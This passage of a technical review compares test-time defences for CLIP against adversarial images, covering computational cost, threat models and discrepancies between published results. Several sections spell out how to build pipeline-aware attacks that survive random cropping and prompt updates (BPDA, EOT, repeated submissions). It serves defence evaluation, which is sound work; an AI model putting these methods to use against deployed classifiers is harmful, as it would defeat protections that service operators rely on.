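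Kim and Um say R-TPT does worse with fewer views because it cannot judge view quality during adaptation, so one bad view can dominate. The cause seems more general, since plain averaging loses slightly more than R-TPT in the table when the number of views falls from 63 to 15. If all views, including the attacked original, are weighted equally, the original makes up 1.6% of the average with 64 views, 6.3% with 16 and 50% with two.

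Using fewer views also seems to weaken the prompt update. On clean images from these seven datasets, R-TPT drops from 58.9% with 63 augmented views to 56.7% with 15, while plain averaging barely changes, from 55.5% to 55.6%. If R-TPT still selects a tenth of the 16 views (15 augmented plus the original), it has only one or two to tune on, and a confidence filter will often choose the attacked original.

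Better weighting is therefore most valuable when there are few views. SS-TPT with 15 augmented views is about as robust as R-TPT with 63, with half as many image encodings. Its lead over R-TPT is largest with one augmented view, but that comparison somewhat favours SS-TPT, because it encodes four images where R-TPT encodes two. R-TPT would need three augmented views to match that number. With one augmented view, SS-TPT's clean accuracy is also 2.5 points below CLIP's, compared with only 0.7 points below with 15, so using one view isn't ideal for mostly clean traffic.

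Adding more views eventually stops improving accuracy. When Zhu and colleagues varied the number of views for RITA on textures, robust accuracy peaked at 96 views, and accuracy on both attacked and clean images was slightly lower at 128.

### Reducing the text encoder's work

Using fewer views saves little when there are many classes. By the estimate above, cutting R-TPT from 64 views to 16 removes 55% of the work for 47 classes but only 9% for 1,000.

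On ImageNet, leaving out the prompt update would save much more computation. Text encoding and its backward pass make up about 89% of R-TPT's computation with ViT-B/16, and probably more with ResNet-50, which takes less computation to encode images. In Sheng and colleagues' ablation on ImageNet and its variants, adding the update to weighted averaging raised clean and robust accuracy by only about two points, for roughly nine times the computation. On textures, the update adds only about a third to the computation needed to encode the views.

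A deployer who wants to keep the update could avoid some of the repetition. Because the prompt resets for each image, the first text encoding is always the same. The system could compute it once and store the derivatives of each class's text feature with respect to the prompt, which are about a million numbers per class, or 2 GB for all of ImageNet at 16-bit precision. Finding the prompt's gradient for a new image would then take only a multiplication, which needs comparatively little computation, and the text encoder would run once per image, after the update. This would remove about two-thirds of the text-side computation without changing the method.

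Another option is to re-encode only the classes that are plausible in at least one view, because classes with almost no probability barely affect the entropy loss. With 50 candidate classes, ImageNet would take about as much compute as textures. This shortcut would change the result slightly and would need testing under attack, because the correct class has to be among the candidates.

### Adapting only suspicious images

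A defence could also check each image first and adapt only if it looks suspicious. *Test-Time Padding* (2025) does this by adding a border around the image and using cosine similarity to measure how much CLIP's image feature changes. If the change exceeds a threshold, the method treats the image as attacked and adapts to it. Other images can go through ordinary CLIP.

The saving depends mainly on false alarms. Suppose a share $a$ of the images are attacked, and the detector flags a share $r$ of attacked images and a share $f$ of clean ones. If the check costs $c_{\text{check}}$ and the full defence costs $c_{\text{defence}}$, the average cost per image is

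$$c_{\text{check}} + \left[a\,r + (1-a)\,f\right] c_{\text{defence}}.$$

Suppose 1% of images are attacked, and the detector catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of clean images. It then flags just under 6% of all images, and about 85% of those flagged are clean. If the check takes two image encodings and R-TPT takes another 88 for each flagged image, the average is about 7 encodings per image, less than a tenth of what running R-TPT on every image would take.

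Clean accuracy could also improve. If R-TPT processed only 5% of clean images, selected regardless of difficulty, its 7.5-point loss on satellite images with ViT-B/16 would shrink to about 0.4 points.

Running the defence only on images that a detector flags lowers robustness, because CLIP alone classifies almost none of the missed attacks correctly. If the defence classifies 44% of attacked images correctly when it runs on every image, using a detector that catches 90% of attacks would reduce this to about 40%. An attacker who can produce images that the detector doesn't flag would avoid the defence altogether.

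Low average computation per query also doesn't reduce the time a flagged image takes, or the capacity needed when many arrive at once. An attacker could slow the service for everyone by sending many images designed to trigger the detector, so an operator would still need to limit how many images each user can send through the full defence.

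## What the attacker is assumed to know, and how to test the defence

Almost every robust accuracy published for these defences was measured using attacks designed against the undefended model. An attacker who accounts for the augmented views and the prompt update could reduce accuracy further. The table lists assumptions about what the attacker knows, from least to most. It covers attackers who want to change the prediction for their own image rather than corrupt predictions for later images.

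| What the attacker knows | How the attack works | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP's weights, but not the text template | PGD on CLIP with another template | One experiment with R-TPT |
| CLIP's weights and the template, but not the defence | PGD or AutoAttack on undefended CLIP | Main results for R-TPT, A-TPT, RITA and SS-TPT |
| That the defence probably transforms the image | DI²-FGSM, which transforms the image randomly at each step | Additional tests of TAPT, RITA and SS-TPT |
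| The whole defence, except its random draws | PGD through the views, prompt update and weights | One test of SS-TPT |

TAPT's main results are harder to classify by what the attacker knows. The paper calls its threat model white-box, which normally means the attacker has full access to the system, but judging by the scores, the attack did not seem to account for the prompt update.

An attacker could also know the random draws if the deployer fixes the random seed, as researchers often do to make experiments repeatable. The attacker could then compute a perturbation for the exact crops the defence will use. A deployed system should therefore draw fresh random numbers for every image.

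### Hiding the text template

A deployer can easily keep the wording of the text prompt private, but attacks computed with other templates still fool CLIP. Sheng and colleagues tested such attacks with ResNet-50 on the texture dataset at a budget of 1/255. R-TPT was the most robust of the methods compared for all six templates, including "a bad photo of the" and "art of the".

The gradient that drives the attack suggests why the template matters so little. If $f$ is the normalised image feature, $g_c$ the normalised text feature of class $c$ and $y$ the correct class, the gradient of the classification loss is

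$$\nabla_f \mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{\tau}\left(\sum_c p_c\, g_c - g_y\right).$$

If a new template adds the same vector $t$ to every class's text feature, all the logits change by the same amount and the probabilities $p_c$ stay the same. The vector also cancels from the gradient, because the probabilities sum to 1. Only the part of the template's effect that differs between classes can change the attack. CLIP normalises its text features, so the cancellation is only approximate, but "art of the" probably shifts most classes in a similar direction.

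This also means an attacker loses little by not knowing R-TPT's tuned prompt, because a single small tuning step on four tokens probably changes the differences between classes less than a new template does. R-TPT gets most of its robustness from predicting on the augmented views, so the attacker's harder problem is making a perturbation that still works after random cropping.

### The case for attacking CLIP alone

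Sheng and colleagues justify using attacks on the undefended model by arguing that attackers can download CLIP but won't know the defence. This argument is somewhat convincing. Few organisations can afford to train a model like CLIP, so most choose from a small number of public versions. An attacker can prepare images on a public copy and use them against many services without studying any of them.

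Stopping these attacks is useful, and a defence that can't stop them, such as TPT, doesn't need to be tested against stronger ones. The test also takes little compute and makes defences easier to compare, since they can all be tested on the same attacked images.

But the same reasoning suggests that the defence won't stay secret either. A deployer who takes CLIP from a short list of public models will probably choose a published defence too. The code for TAPT, R-TPT and SS-TPT is on GitHub, and TAPT's release includes its precomputed statistics. An attacker who suspects a defence could prepare images for each published method and see which ones work. Cryptographers deal with a similar problem by assuming that an attacker knows the whole method and lacks only the key. The closest equivalent to a key here is the defence's random draws, which the attacker can't know but can average over.

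An attacker may also get several attempts. Suppose a defence classifies a particular attacked image correctly on 70% of its random draws. If the attacker can submit the image five times, the chance of at least one success is $1 - 0.7^5$, or 83%. Robust accuracy based on one attempt per image doesn't measure this risk.

Testing with attacks crafted against the undefended model therefore gives a reasonable estimate of protection against someone who hasn't considered the defence. For a service that attackers have a strong reason to target, it gives only an upper bound on protection.

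### What a pipeline-aware attack needs

Let $r$ stand for all the defence's random choices, $P'(x,r)$ for the prompt after its update on image $x$, and $F_y$ for the final probability of the correct class. A pipeline-aware attack looks for the permitted image that makes the defence do worst on average:

$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; \mathbb{E}_r\left[-\log F_y\left(x', P'(x',r), r\right)\right].$$

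A change to the image affects this loss in two ways, because it changes the views and also changes the prompt that the defence tunes on them. Writing $\mathcal{L}$ for the loss on one random draw, the gradient is

$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{dx'} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x'} + \left(\frac{\partial P'}{\partial x'}\right)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial P'}.$$

An attack that treats the tuned prompt as a constant leaves out the last term. This probably matters little for R-TPT, whose prompt update adds little robustness beyond what weighted averaging provides. It could matter much more for TAPT, which gets about half of its robust accuracy from the update.

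The optimiser makes this term difficult to use. On its first step, an Adam-type optimiser moves each prompt value by

$$-\eta\,\frac{g}{|g|+\delta},$$

where $g$ is the gradient for that value, $\eta$ the learning rate and $\delta$ a tiny constant, usually $10^{-8}$. (AdamW also applies a small weight decay.) As noted earlier, this step depends almost entirely on the sign of $g$. An attacker who differentiates through the formula literally will therefore see almost no connection between the image and the tuned prompt, even though the connection exists. A better attack would run the real optimiser in the forward pass but pretend in the backward pass that it took an ordinary gradient step.

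Kim and Um use this kind of substitution for augmentations that have no useful gradient. They take the technique from Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), who call it Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). Kim and Um's version uses a straight-through estimator, which usually treats the operation as if it had left its input unchanged.

When computing gradients, an attack can reasonably treat colour rounding as leaving the image unchanged, but it can't do the same for cropping. If a view enlarges the right half of a 224-pixel-wide image to full width, the view's column 112 comes from column 168 of the original. An attack that ignores the crop will apply that column's gradient 56 pixels too far to the left. Cropping and resizing are differentiable, so the attack should use their actual gradients and keep the approximation for other operations. Kim and Um say only that they used the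 approximation for non-differentiable transforms, so anyone repeating their test should check how the code handles crops.

The attack also has to average over random draws, a method called Expectation over Transformation (EOT). Each draw gives a noisy estimate of how a pixel affects the loss, and PGD uses only the sign of the estimate. If the noise is roughly normal and its standard deviation is five times the true effect, one draw gives the correct sign 58% of the time. Averaging 10 draws raises this to 74%, and averaging 100 raises it to 98%.

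Noisy gradients also mean that the attack needs more steps, so the tester can check whether it has enough by adding steps and draws until accuracy stops falling. The tester should also try several versions of the attack, such as one that treats the view weights as constants and one that targets plain averaging. An image should count as robust only if the defence classifies it correctly under all of them. Reporting a separate accuracy for each attack can overstate robustness, since different attacks may succeed on different images.

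### Checking whether stronger attacks do more damage

Some weak tests are easy to recognise from their results. Accuracy should fall as the perturbation budget grows, and an attack with more knowledge of the defence should do at least as much damage as one with less. A gradient-free attack such as Square Attack shouldn't beat a gradient-based attack with full access.

The Aircraft results show why even a basic check is useful. Kim and Um's attack on CLIP's ResNet-50 at 1/255 cut accuracy from 15.7% to 0.0%. This supports the earlier suspicion that Sheng and colleagues' attack, which left accuracy unchanged, never took effect on that dataset.

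The same kind of check applies to the defended systems. Kim and Um ran five attacks on Caltech101 and a texture dataset. The next table gives robust accuracy on Caltech101 for ResNet-50, with 15 augmented views for the three methods that use them. The last column shows accuracy under PGD run through SS-TPT's pipeline.

| Defence | PGD | AutoAttack | DI²-FGSM | Carlini-Wagner | Pipeline-aware PGD |
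|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 67.9% | 70.7% | 63.3% | 77.0% | 66.9% |
| TTC | 47.4% | 45.2% | 42.0% | 59.4% | 54.5% |
| DOC | 46.7% | 46.8% | 41.8% | 61.8% | 57.9% |
| R-TPT | 69.3% | 73.6% | 66.5% | 76.0% | 66.2% |
| SS-TPT | 81.0% | 80.6% | 75.2% | 81.2% | 69.3% |

R-TPT scores 73.6% under AutoAttack, 69.3% under ordinary PGD and 66.5% under DI²-FGSM, although AutoAttack would normally be the hardest of the three. On textures it scores 32.7%, 27.1% and 26.4%, in the same order. This ordering would be expected if the attacks were computed against undefended CLIP and the resulting images were then given to R-TPT. AutoAttack does not optimise perturbations to survive cropping, whereas DI²-FGSM computes them on randomly transformed copies of the image.

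The difference between PGD and DI²-FGSM isn't entirely due to those transformations, because Kim and Um gave DI²-FGSM twice as many steps. Still, DI²-FGSM lowers SS-TPT's accuracy from 81.0% to 75.2%, and an attacker can run it without knowing anything about the defence, so even a basic evaluation should include it.

The Carlini-Wagner test has a similar problem. Kim and Um ran the attack for 500 iterations but set its confidence margin to zero, so its loss doesn't reward pushing an image beyond the point where CLIP changes its answer. A slight crop may then return the image to the correct class. The attack also limits the overall size of the perturbation rather than the largest change to any pixel, so its results aren't directly comparable with those at a budget of 1/255.

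R-TPT's own results contain a similar reversal. FGSM takes only one step and is weaker than PGD against CLIP alone. On textures, Sheng and colleagues found that CLIP keeps 13.4% accuracy under FGSM but only 0.8% under PGD. R-TPT, however, is slightly less accurate under FGSM than under PGD, with 32.5% compared with 33.5% on textures and 49.2% compared with 51.9% on flowers. PGD's extra steps make the attack more effective against CLIP but apparently don't help against R-TPT.

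*TAME* also reports a higher average for R-TPT under AutoAttack than under PGD. This means only that AutoAttack, usually a demanding test, can't be relied on as one when it attacks a different system from the one being measured. It doesn't show that R-TPT has no robustness.

### Which prompts TAPT's attack targets

Wang and colleagues write the attack as

$$x' = \arg\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon} \mathcal{L}\left(\mathcal{I}(x'), \mathcal{T}(y)\right).$$

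This formula omits the visual and text prompts, $P_v$ and $P_t$, which appear in the paper's formula for adversarial prompt tuning. Taken literally, it describes an attack on plain CLIP with handwritten text, but the results suggest otherwise. The next table compares average accuracy for independent prompts at a budget of 1/255.

| Model | Trained prompt, PGD | Trained prompt, AutoAttack | TAPT, PGD | TAPT, AutoAttack |
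|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 22.7% | 17.2% | 48.1% | 53.8% |
| ViT-B/32 | 20.8% | 11.0% | 46.6% | 49.0% |

The trained prompts do worse under AutoAttack, as expected if the attack targets CLIP with those prompts in place. TAPT, like R-TPT, does better under AutoAttack, most likely because the attack on TAPT used the starting prompt and TAPT then tuned a new one. In that case, "white-box" would mean that the attacker has access to CLIP and the starting prompt, but not to the defence as it runs.

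The pattern varies by dataset. On Caltech101 with ViT-B/32, TAPT's accuracy is 1.5 to 3.1 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, depending on the prompt design. The trained prompts' accuracy is 17.6 to 18.9 points lower, so much of AutoAttack's extra strength still doesn't carry over to TAPT.

### TAPT's adaptive attacks

Wang and colleagues also tested TAPT against two attacks they call adaptive because the attacker takes the defence into account. The "defense-aware" attacker, who knows that TAPT adjusts its prompts to the input, uses varied inputs to make the perturbation transfer better. TAPT's average accuracy under this attack was 50.1%, two points higher than under ordinary PGD.

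It appears to be the same DI²-FGSM attack as in the main results, where Wang and colleagues classify it as black-box. The accuracies on Caltech101 (80.5%) and flowers (51.1%) are identical in both places. The attack doesn't use TAPT's losses or its prompt update, so it tests TAPT against someone who guesses that the defence varies its inputs, not someone who attacks TAPT itself.

The other attack, which the paper calls white-box, optimises the image against both CLIP's similarity loss and TAPT's alignment loss. It lowered average accuracy to 46.3%, only 1.8 points lower than under ordinary PGD. On ImageNet, accuracy was 48.9% under this attack and 49.9% under ordinary PGD.

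This attack still omits the entropy loss, which contributed more to robust accuracy in TAPT's ablation than the alignment loss it includes. Including the alignment loss may even weaken the attack, since the attacker's goal is a wrong prediction, however well the image matches TAPT's statistics. A more direct attack would maximise the classification loss after the prompt update, with both losses inside that update.

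Wang and colleagues say the white-box attack converges much more slowly than PGD. That is a reason to run more steps, which an attacker usually has time to run because they prepare images in advance. Wang and colleagues instead argue that attackers face a dilemma, because ignoring the defence leaves TAPT more accurate and accounting for it makes the attack less effective.

They don't report how many steps or random draws this attack used, or whether its gradients passed through the prompt update. So although the 46.3% is better evidence than the main results, it doesn't establish how TAPT performs against an attacker who targets the whole defence.

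### SS-TPT's pipeline-aware test

Kim and Um run the most complete test of any of these defences. Their attack maximises the classification loss of SS-TPT's final prediction and passes gradients through the whole pipeline, using the BPDA substitute where needed. At every PGD step, it averages over 10 random draws, each with 15 augmented views, as many as the defence uses.

When the attacker knew the pipeline, SS-TPT's accuracy fell from 81.0% under ordinary PGD to 69.3% on Caltech101, and from 34.6% to 22.1% on textures. Both drops are about 12 points, which on textures is more than a third of its robust accuracy. SS-TPT still scored far higher than undefended CLIP does under ordinary PGD (5.2% on Caltech101 and 2.1% on textures).

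A stronger attack might lower these figures further. The pipeline-aware attack uses the same settings as the ordinary PGD attack. For ResNet-50, these are one random start and seven steps, each a quarter of the budget. Seven steps can move a pixel value by at most 1.75 times the budget, but the permitted range is twice the budget wide. A value that starts in the lowest eighth of the range therefore can't reach the top, even if every step increases it.

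Noise slows the attack further. If averaging 10 draws gives the correct sign 74% of the time, as in the earlier example, the expected progress over seven steps is only about 0.84 of the budget. Kim and Um use 100 steps for their ordinary attacks on vision transformers, so it would be useful to test the pipeline-aware attack with at least as many.

The comparison with the other methods is also uneven. Kim and Um describe an attack only on SS-TPT's prediction and don't mention attacks through the other defences. The results suggest that they tested the other methods on the images made to attack SS-TPT. On Caltech101, DOC scores 57.9% in the pipeline-aware column but 46.7% under ordinary PGD, and TTC scores 54.5% and 47.4%. An attack through either defence's own pipeline should do at least as much damage as one that ignores it.

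Plain averaging shows the same problem. It scores 66.9% in the pipeline-aware column but 63.3% under DI²-FGSM, which uses no knowledge of the defence. A well-designed attack through plain averaging should lower the score at least as much as DI²-FGSM, since it can use random transformations and also exploit how the system combines the views.

SS-TPT has the highest accuracy in this column even though the attack was probably matched most closely to it, which counts in its favour. But its lead over R-TPT on Caltech101 shrinks from 11.7 points under ordinary PGD to 3.1 here, and R-TPT's accuracy of 66.2% would probably be lower against an attack designed for it. The test can't show which method would be more accurate if each were attacked through its own pipeline.

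It also covers only ResNet-50 on two datasets, at a budget of 1/255. SS-TPT's results with ViT-B/16 at 4/255 come from attacks on CLIP alone. A larger budget makes it much easier for an attacker to build a perturbation that survives cropping, so the accuracy loss from a pipeline-aware attack may be larger at 4/255.

Computing time helps explain why stronger tests are rare. An attack with 100 steps and 10 draws per step runs the defence 1,000 times for every image. At SS-TPT's published speed of 0.74 seconds per image, that takes more than 12 minutes, not counting the additional backward passes. All 2,465 images of Caltech101 would take about three weeks on one GPU. A random sample of 500 images would take a little over four days and measure accuracy to within about four percentage points, enough to detect a large failure. Much of the 0.74 seconds is probably overhead, so efficient code could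 reduce these times considerably.

### Evidence from earlier adaptive defences

*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) examines defences for image classifiers that optimise something at test time, often the input or the model's parameters. Under attacks designed for each defence, none was significantly more robust than the fixed model underneath, and some were less robust despite needing more computation.

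Their result doesn't transfer directly to SS-TPT on ordinary CLIP. The fixed model's robust accuracy is close to zero, so even a much weakened defence could improve on it. SS-TPT kept 69.3% on Caltech101 in its pipeline-aware test. Averaging predictions over random crops may also give real protection against very small perturbations, because one perturbation has to work in many positions and at many scales.

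The warning applies more closely to test-time defences on TeCoA, the adversarially trained copy of CLIP. R-TPT appears to add 8.6 points to TeCoA's average robust accuracy, but the attacker had full access to TeCoA and didn't account for R-TPT. Some or all of the gain could disappear if the attack also accounted for R-TPT. The same applies to SS-TPT, which raises TeCoA's average from 11.6% to 18.1% in Kim and Um's tests on ten datasets.

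No independent group appears to have published a pipeline-aware test of TAPT or R-TPT. Kim and Um come closest for R-TPT, but they probably used adversarial images made to attack SS-TPT. They tested TAPT only against attacks on CLIP itself. *TAME* reran both methods under PGD and AutoAttack, but R-TPT scored higher under AutoAttack than under PGD, which suggests that those attacks didn't go through the whole defence either.

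## Comparing published results and choosing a defence

The published averages for these defences come from different models, perturbation budgets, attacks, numbers of views and datasets. The table lists the main robust accuracies under PGD.

| Method | CLIP version | Budget | PGD steps | Views | Datasets | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-TPT | ResNet-50 | 1/255 | 7 | 64 | 8 | 45.8% |
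| SS-TPT | ResNet-50 | 1/255 | 7 | 16 | 10 | 46.8% |
| TAPT | ViT-B/16 | 1/255 | 100 | 64 | 11 | 48.1% |
| RITA | ViT-B/16 | 1/255 | 7 | 64 | 8 | 52.7% |
| R-TPT | ViT-B/16 | 4/255 | 100 | 64 | 8 | 41.2% |
| SS-TPT | ViT-B/16 | 4/255 | 100 | 16 | 10 | 41.1% |
| A-TPT | ViT-B/16 | 4/255 | 100 | 64 | 8 | 45.7% |
| RITA | ViT-B/16 | 4/255 | 7 | 64 | 8 | 35.0% |

Zhu and colleagues report seven steps for the larger budget and presumably used the same number for the smaller one. TAME reaches 51.6% and TAPT 48.1% with the same model, budget and 11 datasets, but TAME uses 256 views.

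These rows can't be ranked because results for the same defence vary too much between papers. Across five papers, R-TPT's average on ViT-B/16 ranges from 33.1% to 50.5%, nearly as wide a range as the whole table. RITA's 52.7% is 11.5 points higher than the 41.2% listed for R-TPT on the same model, but R-TPT scored 50.5% when Zhu and colleagues ran it in their own test.

Smaller gaps can disappear once the settings match. On ResNet-50, SS-TPT's reported average is one point higher than R-TPT's, but it includes two extra datasets, one of scenes and one of food, on which SS-TPT does better than usual. Over the eight datasets the two papers share, SS-TPT averages 45.1%. R-TPT's average includes 17.5% on Aircraft, where the attack seems to have failed. Zhu and colleagues measured 11.8% for R-TPT on that dataset, and with this figure R-TPT also averages 45.1%. The two methods were also level in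 the earlier comparison over seven datasets.

### Aircraft and reused results

The attack on Aircraft apparently failed in Sheng and colleagues' experiments, which inflates their averages. Aircraft contributes 2.0 points of the 2.4% average for undefended ResNet-50. Kim and Um measured 0.0% on that dataset, which would lower the average to 0.4%. Hai and colleagues also measured 0.0%, using ViT-B/16. They report 13.2% for R-TPT on Aircraft, where Sheng and colleagues report 23.9%, so their average for R-TPT is 39.9% rather than 41.2%.

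The other seven scores that Hai and colleagues report for R-TPT on ViT-B/16 are identical to those of Sheng and colleagues. Separate runs with random augmentations would be unlikely to match this closely, so the figures probably come from the earlier paper. Reusing published baselines is common and saves computation, but it causes problems when the label or the setting changes.

Three of the comparisons with A-TPT seem to have this problem:

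- Hai and colleagues describe their "TPT-Ensemble" baseline as TPT followed by averaging. On ViT-B/16, its scores match Sheng and colleagues' plain averaging, which tunes nothing, on every dataset except Aircraft under attack.
- For ResNet-50, Hai and colleagues specify a one-step attack. Their figures for R-TPT on ImageNet and its variants are identical to those Sheng and colleagues obtained with seven steps, so A-TPT's lead of about half a point may compare two different attacks.
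- In their tests with Carlini-Wagner, DeepFool and FGSM, which they label as ViT-B/32, the R-TPT figures match an earlier table that appears to use ResNet-50. A-TPT's lead there may compare two different models.

The mislabelled baseline also affects A-TPT's ablation, which starts from it. If the baseline doesn't update the prompt, part of the gain credited to attention could come from prompt tuning. The error is probably small, because the version with the original attention maps does tune the prompt and scores only half a point higher than the baseline.

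A-TPT's main result, a 5.8-point lead over R-TPT on ViT-B/16, is more reliable because both papers specify the same budget and 100 steps. Still, no other group appears to have rerun A-TPT.

### TPT's conflicting scores

TPT's results differ the most between papers. With ViT-B/16, Sheng and colleagues report an average robust accuracy of 2.9% at a budget of 4/255, with nonzero accuracy only on Aircraft, while Zhu and colleagues report 39.3% at 1/255. The difference in budget doesn't fully explain the gap, because TPT still scores 21.9% in Zhu and colleagues' test at 4/255. Undefended CLIP scores 0.1% in that test, so the attack does work on CLIP.

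The number of attack steps may explain part of the difference. Seven steps probably leave an image closer to the class boundary than 100 steps do, so TPT's small update can sometimes correct the prediction. The perturbation from a shorter attack may also depend less on exact pixel positions, so that cropping disrupts it less. That would explain why R-TPT does worse against the shorter attack. Over the seven datasets other than Aircraft, R-TPT averages 36.4% in Zhu and colleagues' seven-step test and 43.7% in Sheng and colleagues' 100-step test.

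Alternatively, Zhu and colleagues' version of TPT may average the views instead of classifying the original image. Its clean accuracy matches ordinary TPT's on six of the eight datasets, which doesn't suggest averaging, but Zhu and colleagues may have taken those figures from the earlier paper.

The papers agree that TPT fails on ResNet-50. Zhu and colleagues report 2.1%, but this may not be an independent result, because their figures match Sheng and colleagues' on every dataset except Aircraft. Kim and Um got 1.2% in their own run. The scores near zero are therefore better supported, and the 39.3% is weak evidence that TPT alone is a useful defence.

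### RITA's lead and its class descriptions

In Zhu and colleagues' tests, plain averaging consistently matches or slightly exceeds R-TPT in robustness, and RITA is slightly more robust than both. The table gives average robust accuracy over eight datasets, except in the last row.

| Model and budget | Plain averaging | R-TPT | RITA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 1/255 | 45.2% | 43.0% | 46.4% |
| ViT-B/32, 1/255 | 48.3% | 47.9% | 49.7% |
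| ViT-B/16, 1/255 | 51.6% | 50.5% | 52.7% |
| ViT-B/32, 4/255 | 32.0% | 31.4% | 32.9% |
| ViT-B/16, 4/255 | 33.8% | 33.1% | 35.0% |
| ViT-B/16 on ImageNet, 1/255 | 54.4% | 54.4% | 55.1% |

This seems to contradict Sheng and colleagues, who found R-TPT 4.5 to 7.5 points more robust than plain averaging on the same eight datasets. Differences in the text prompts may explain much of the conflict. RITA's prompts include class descriptions written by a language model, and Zhu and colleagues don't say whether the other methods used them. The accuracies on clean images suggest that plain averaging used them and R-TPT did not. The next table compares these accuracies on ViT-B/16.

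| Dataset | Averaging, Sheng and colleagues | Averaging, Zhu and colleagues | RITA | R-TPT, both papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 43.2% | 50.9% | 51.5% | 46.4% |
| Flowers | 65.9% | 70.8% | 71.6% | 68.7% |
| Pets | 86.2% | 88.7% | 89.8% | 87.2% |
| Cars | 65.7% | 63.2% | 64.2% | 67.0% |

In Zhu and colleagues' paper, plain averaging scores close to RITA. It does much better than the earlier version on textures and flowers, and worse on cars. Different augmentations could explain some of these differences, but they are unlikely to raise accuracy on clean textures well above undefended CLIP's 44.4%. R-TPT's clean accuracies are identical in the two papers, and Sheng and colleagues used only the prompt "a photo of a".

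The robust accuracies fit this explanation. At 1/255, plain averaging leads R-TPT by 4.2 points on flowers, 3.5 on textures and 2.5 on pets, and the two are within about a point of each other on the other five datasets. The result suggests that better fixed prompts can improve robustness about as much as R-TPT's prompt update and weights do, not that the update and weights are useless. Fixed prompts also take less computation, because a deployer can encode the descriptions once and store the features.

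If plain averaging did use the descriptions, RITA's optimal transport, prompt tuning and cache together add only 0.7 to 1.4 points in the first table. Under DI²-FGSM, RITA's lead over plain averaging falls to 0.5 points (46.2% against 45.7%).

RITA's improvement on clean images is also smaller than it appears. Zhu and colleagues compare its 62.0% on ViT-B/16 with 53.2% for undefended CLIP, a gain of 8.8 points. Their table row for undefended CLIP is identical to Sheng and colleagues' row for ResNet-50. Sheng and colleagues and Hai and colleagues both report 61.4% for undefended CLIP on ViT-B/16, which would make RITA's gain 0.6 points.

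### Losses on clean images

Most defences change average clean accuracy across the eight datasets by only a few points, but the loss on a single dataset can be large. All results in the table use ViT-B/16, and TTC's figures come from Hai and colleagues.

| Method | Average | Satellite images (EuroSAT) | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 61.4% | 42.2% | 65.5% |
| Plain averaging | 58.4% | 28.2% | 65.7% |
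| MTA | 62.3% | 42.5% | 67.7% |
| R-TPT | 61.1% | 34.7% | 67.0% |
| A-TPT | 63.0% | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| RITA | 62.0% | 33.4% | 64.2% |
| TTC | 58.9% | 47.4% | 55.0% |

R-TPT's average clean accuracy falls by 0.3 points only because it loses 7.5 points on EuroSAT. Its average over the other seven datasets rises by about 0.8 points. RITA loses 8.8 points on EuroSAT, but this appears as a gain of nearly ten points in Zhu and colleagues' table because they compare RITA's 33.4% with ResNet-50's 23.7%.

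R-TPT reduces accuracy on EuroSAT more as the CLIP model improves. The drop is 2.5 points for ResNet-50, 3.8 for ViT-B/32, 7.5 for ViT-B/16 and 10.8 for ViT-L/14, which falls from 55.1% to 44.3%. The larger models probably make better use of the whole scene, which a crop removes. Someone who upgrades CLIP without changing the defence may therefore lose much of the improvement on similar images.

SS-TPT lowers ResNet-50's average clean accuracy over ten datasets from 55.8% to 55.1%, but it loses 3.8 points on food and 2.9 on flowers. TTC gains accuracy on EuroSAT and loses 10.5 points on cars. Its EuroSAT gain is larger with ViT-B/32, where accuracy rises from 35.8% to 53.0%. Perturbing clean images is unlikely to add 17 points, so TTC's code may use different text prompts.

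### Adding a defence to a fine-tuned encoder

On TeCoA, R-TPT raised average robust accuracy from 13.1% to 21.7% in Sheng and colleagues' test. Zhu and colleagues tried several defences on TeCoA, FARE and PMG, a model whose adversarial fine-tuning uses the original CLIP as a guide:

| Encoder | Clean | Attacked | Attacked, with plain averaging | Attacked, with R-TPT | Attacked, with RITA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
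| TeCoA | 35.2% | 23.8% | 30.9% | 31.1% | 31.7% |
| PMG | 36.5% | 26.1% | 31.5% | 31.4% | 32.6% |
| FARE | 46.4% | 23.3% | 39.9% | 40.0% | 41.0% |

Without a test-time defence, FARE and TeCoA have almost the same robust accuracy, yet RITA adds 17.7 points to FARE and only 7.9 to TeCoA. Sheng and colleagues point out that clean accuracy limits what such a defence can achieve. Removing the whole effect of a perturbation would only restore the encoder's prediction on the clean image, which may be wrong. The gap between clean and robust accuracy is 23.1 points for FARE and 11.4 points for TeCoA.

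The same limit appears across datasets. In Sheng and colleagues' test, TeCoA classified 66.9% of clean pet images and 15.8% of attacked ones correctly, and R-TPT raised accuracy on the attacked images to 40.1%. On cars, TeCoA classified only 10.2% of clean images correctly, and R-TPT raised accuracy on attacked images from 1.0% to 3.5%.

The size of the gap isn't the only factor, because RITA closes a smaller share of it for adversarially trained models: 77% for FARE, 69% for TeCoA and about 63% for PMG, compared with about 85% for ordinary ViT-B/16 at a budget of 1/255. Sheng and colleagues suggest that attacks computed on adversarially trained models are harder to defend against. Such a model ignores many small, position-dependent changes, so a perturbation that fools it may have to change the image in a way that survives cropping.

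The choice of encoder matters much more here than the choice of test-time method. Plain averaging accounts for 16.6 of the 17.7 points that RITA adds to FARE, and the three methods in the table are within about a point of each other on every encoder. The exception is MTA, which in the same test lowered robust accuracy on TeCoA from 23.8% to 21.4% and on PMG from 26.1% to 23.5%.

Fine-tuning CLIP gives up a lot of accuracy in return for some protection that doesn't depend on the test-time defence. In published results at 4/255, R-TPT reaches 57.1% clean and 36.6% robust accuracy on ordinary ViT-B/32, compared with 30.9% and 21.7% on the fine-tuned TeCoA encoder. But each attack targeted the encoder in use and ignored R-TPT. If an attacker found a way around R-TPT, ordinary CLIP would have almost no robustness left, while TeCoA would still have roughly 13%.

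### Counterattacks

Test-time counterattack (TTC) tunes no prompt and needs no text encoding. It adds a second small perturbation to the image, chosen to push the image feature as far as possible from its current position:

$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon_{\text{ca}}} \|f(x+\delta) - f(x)\|_2 .$$

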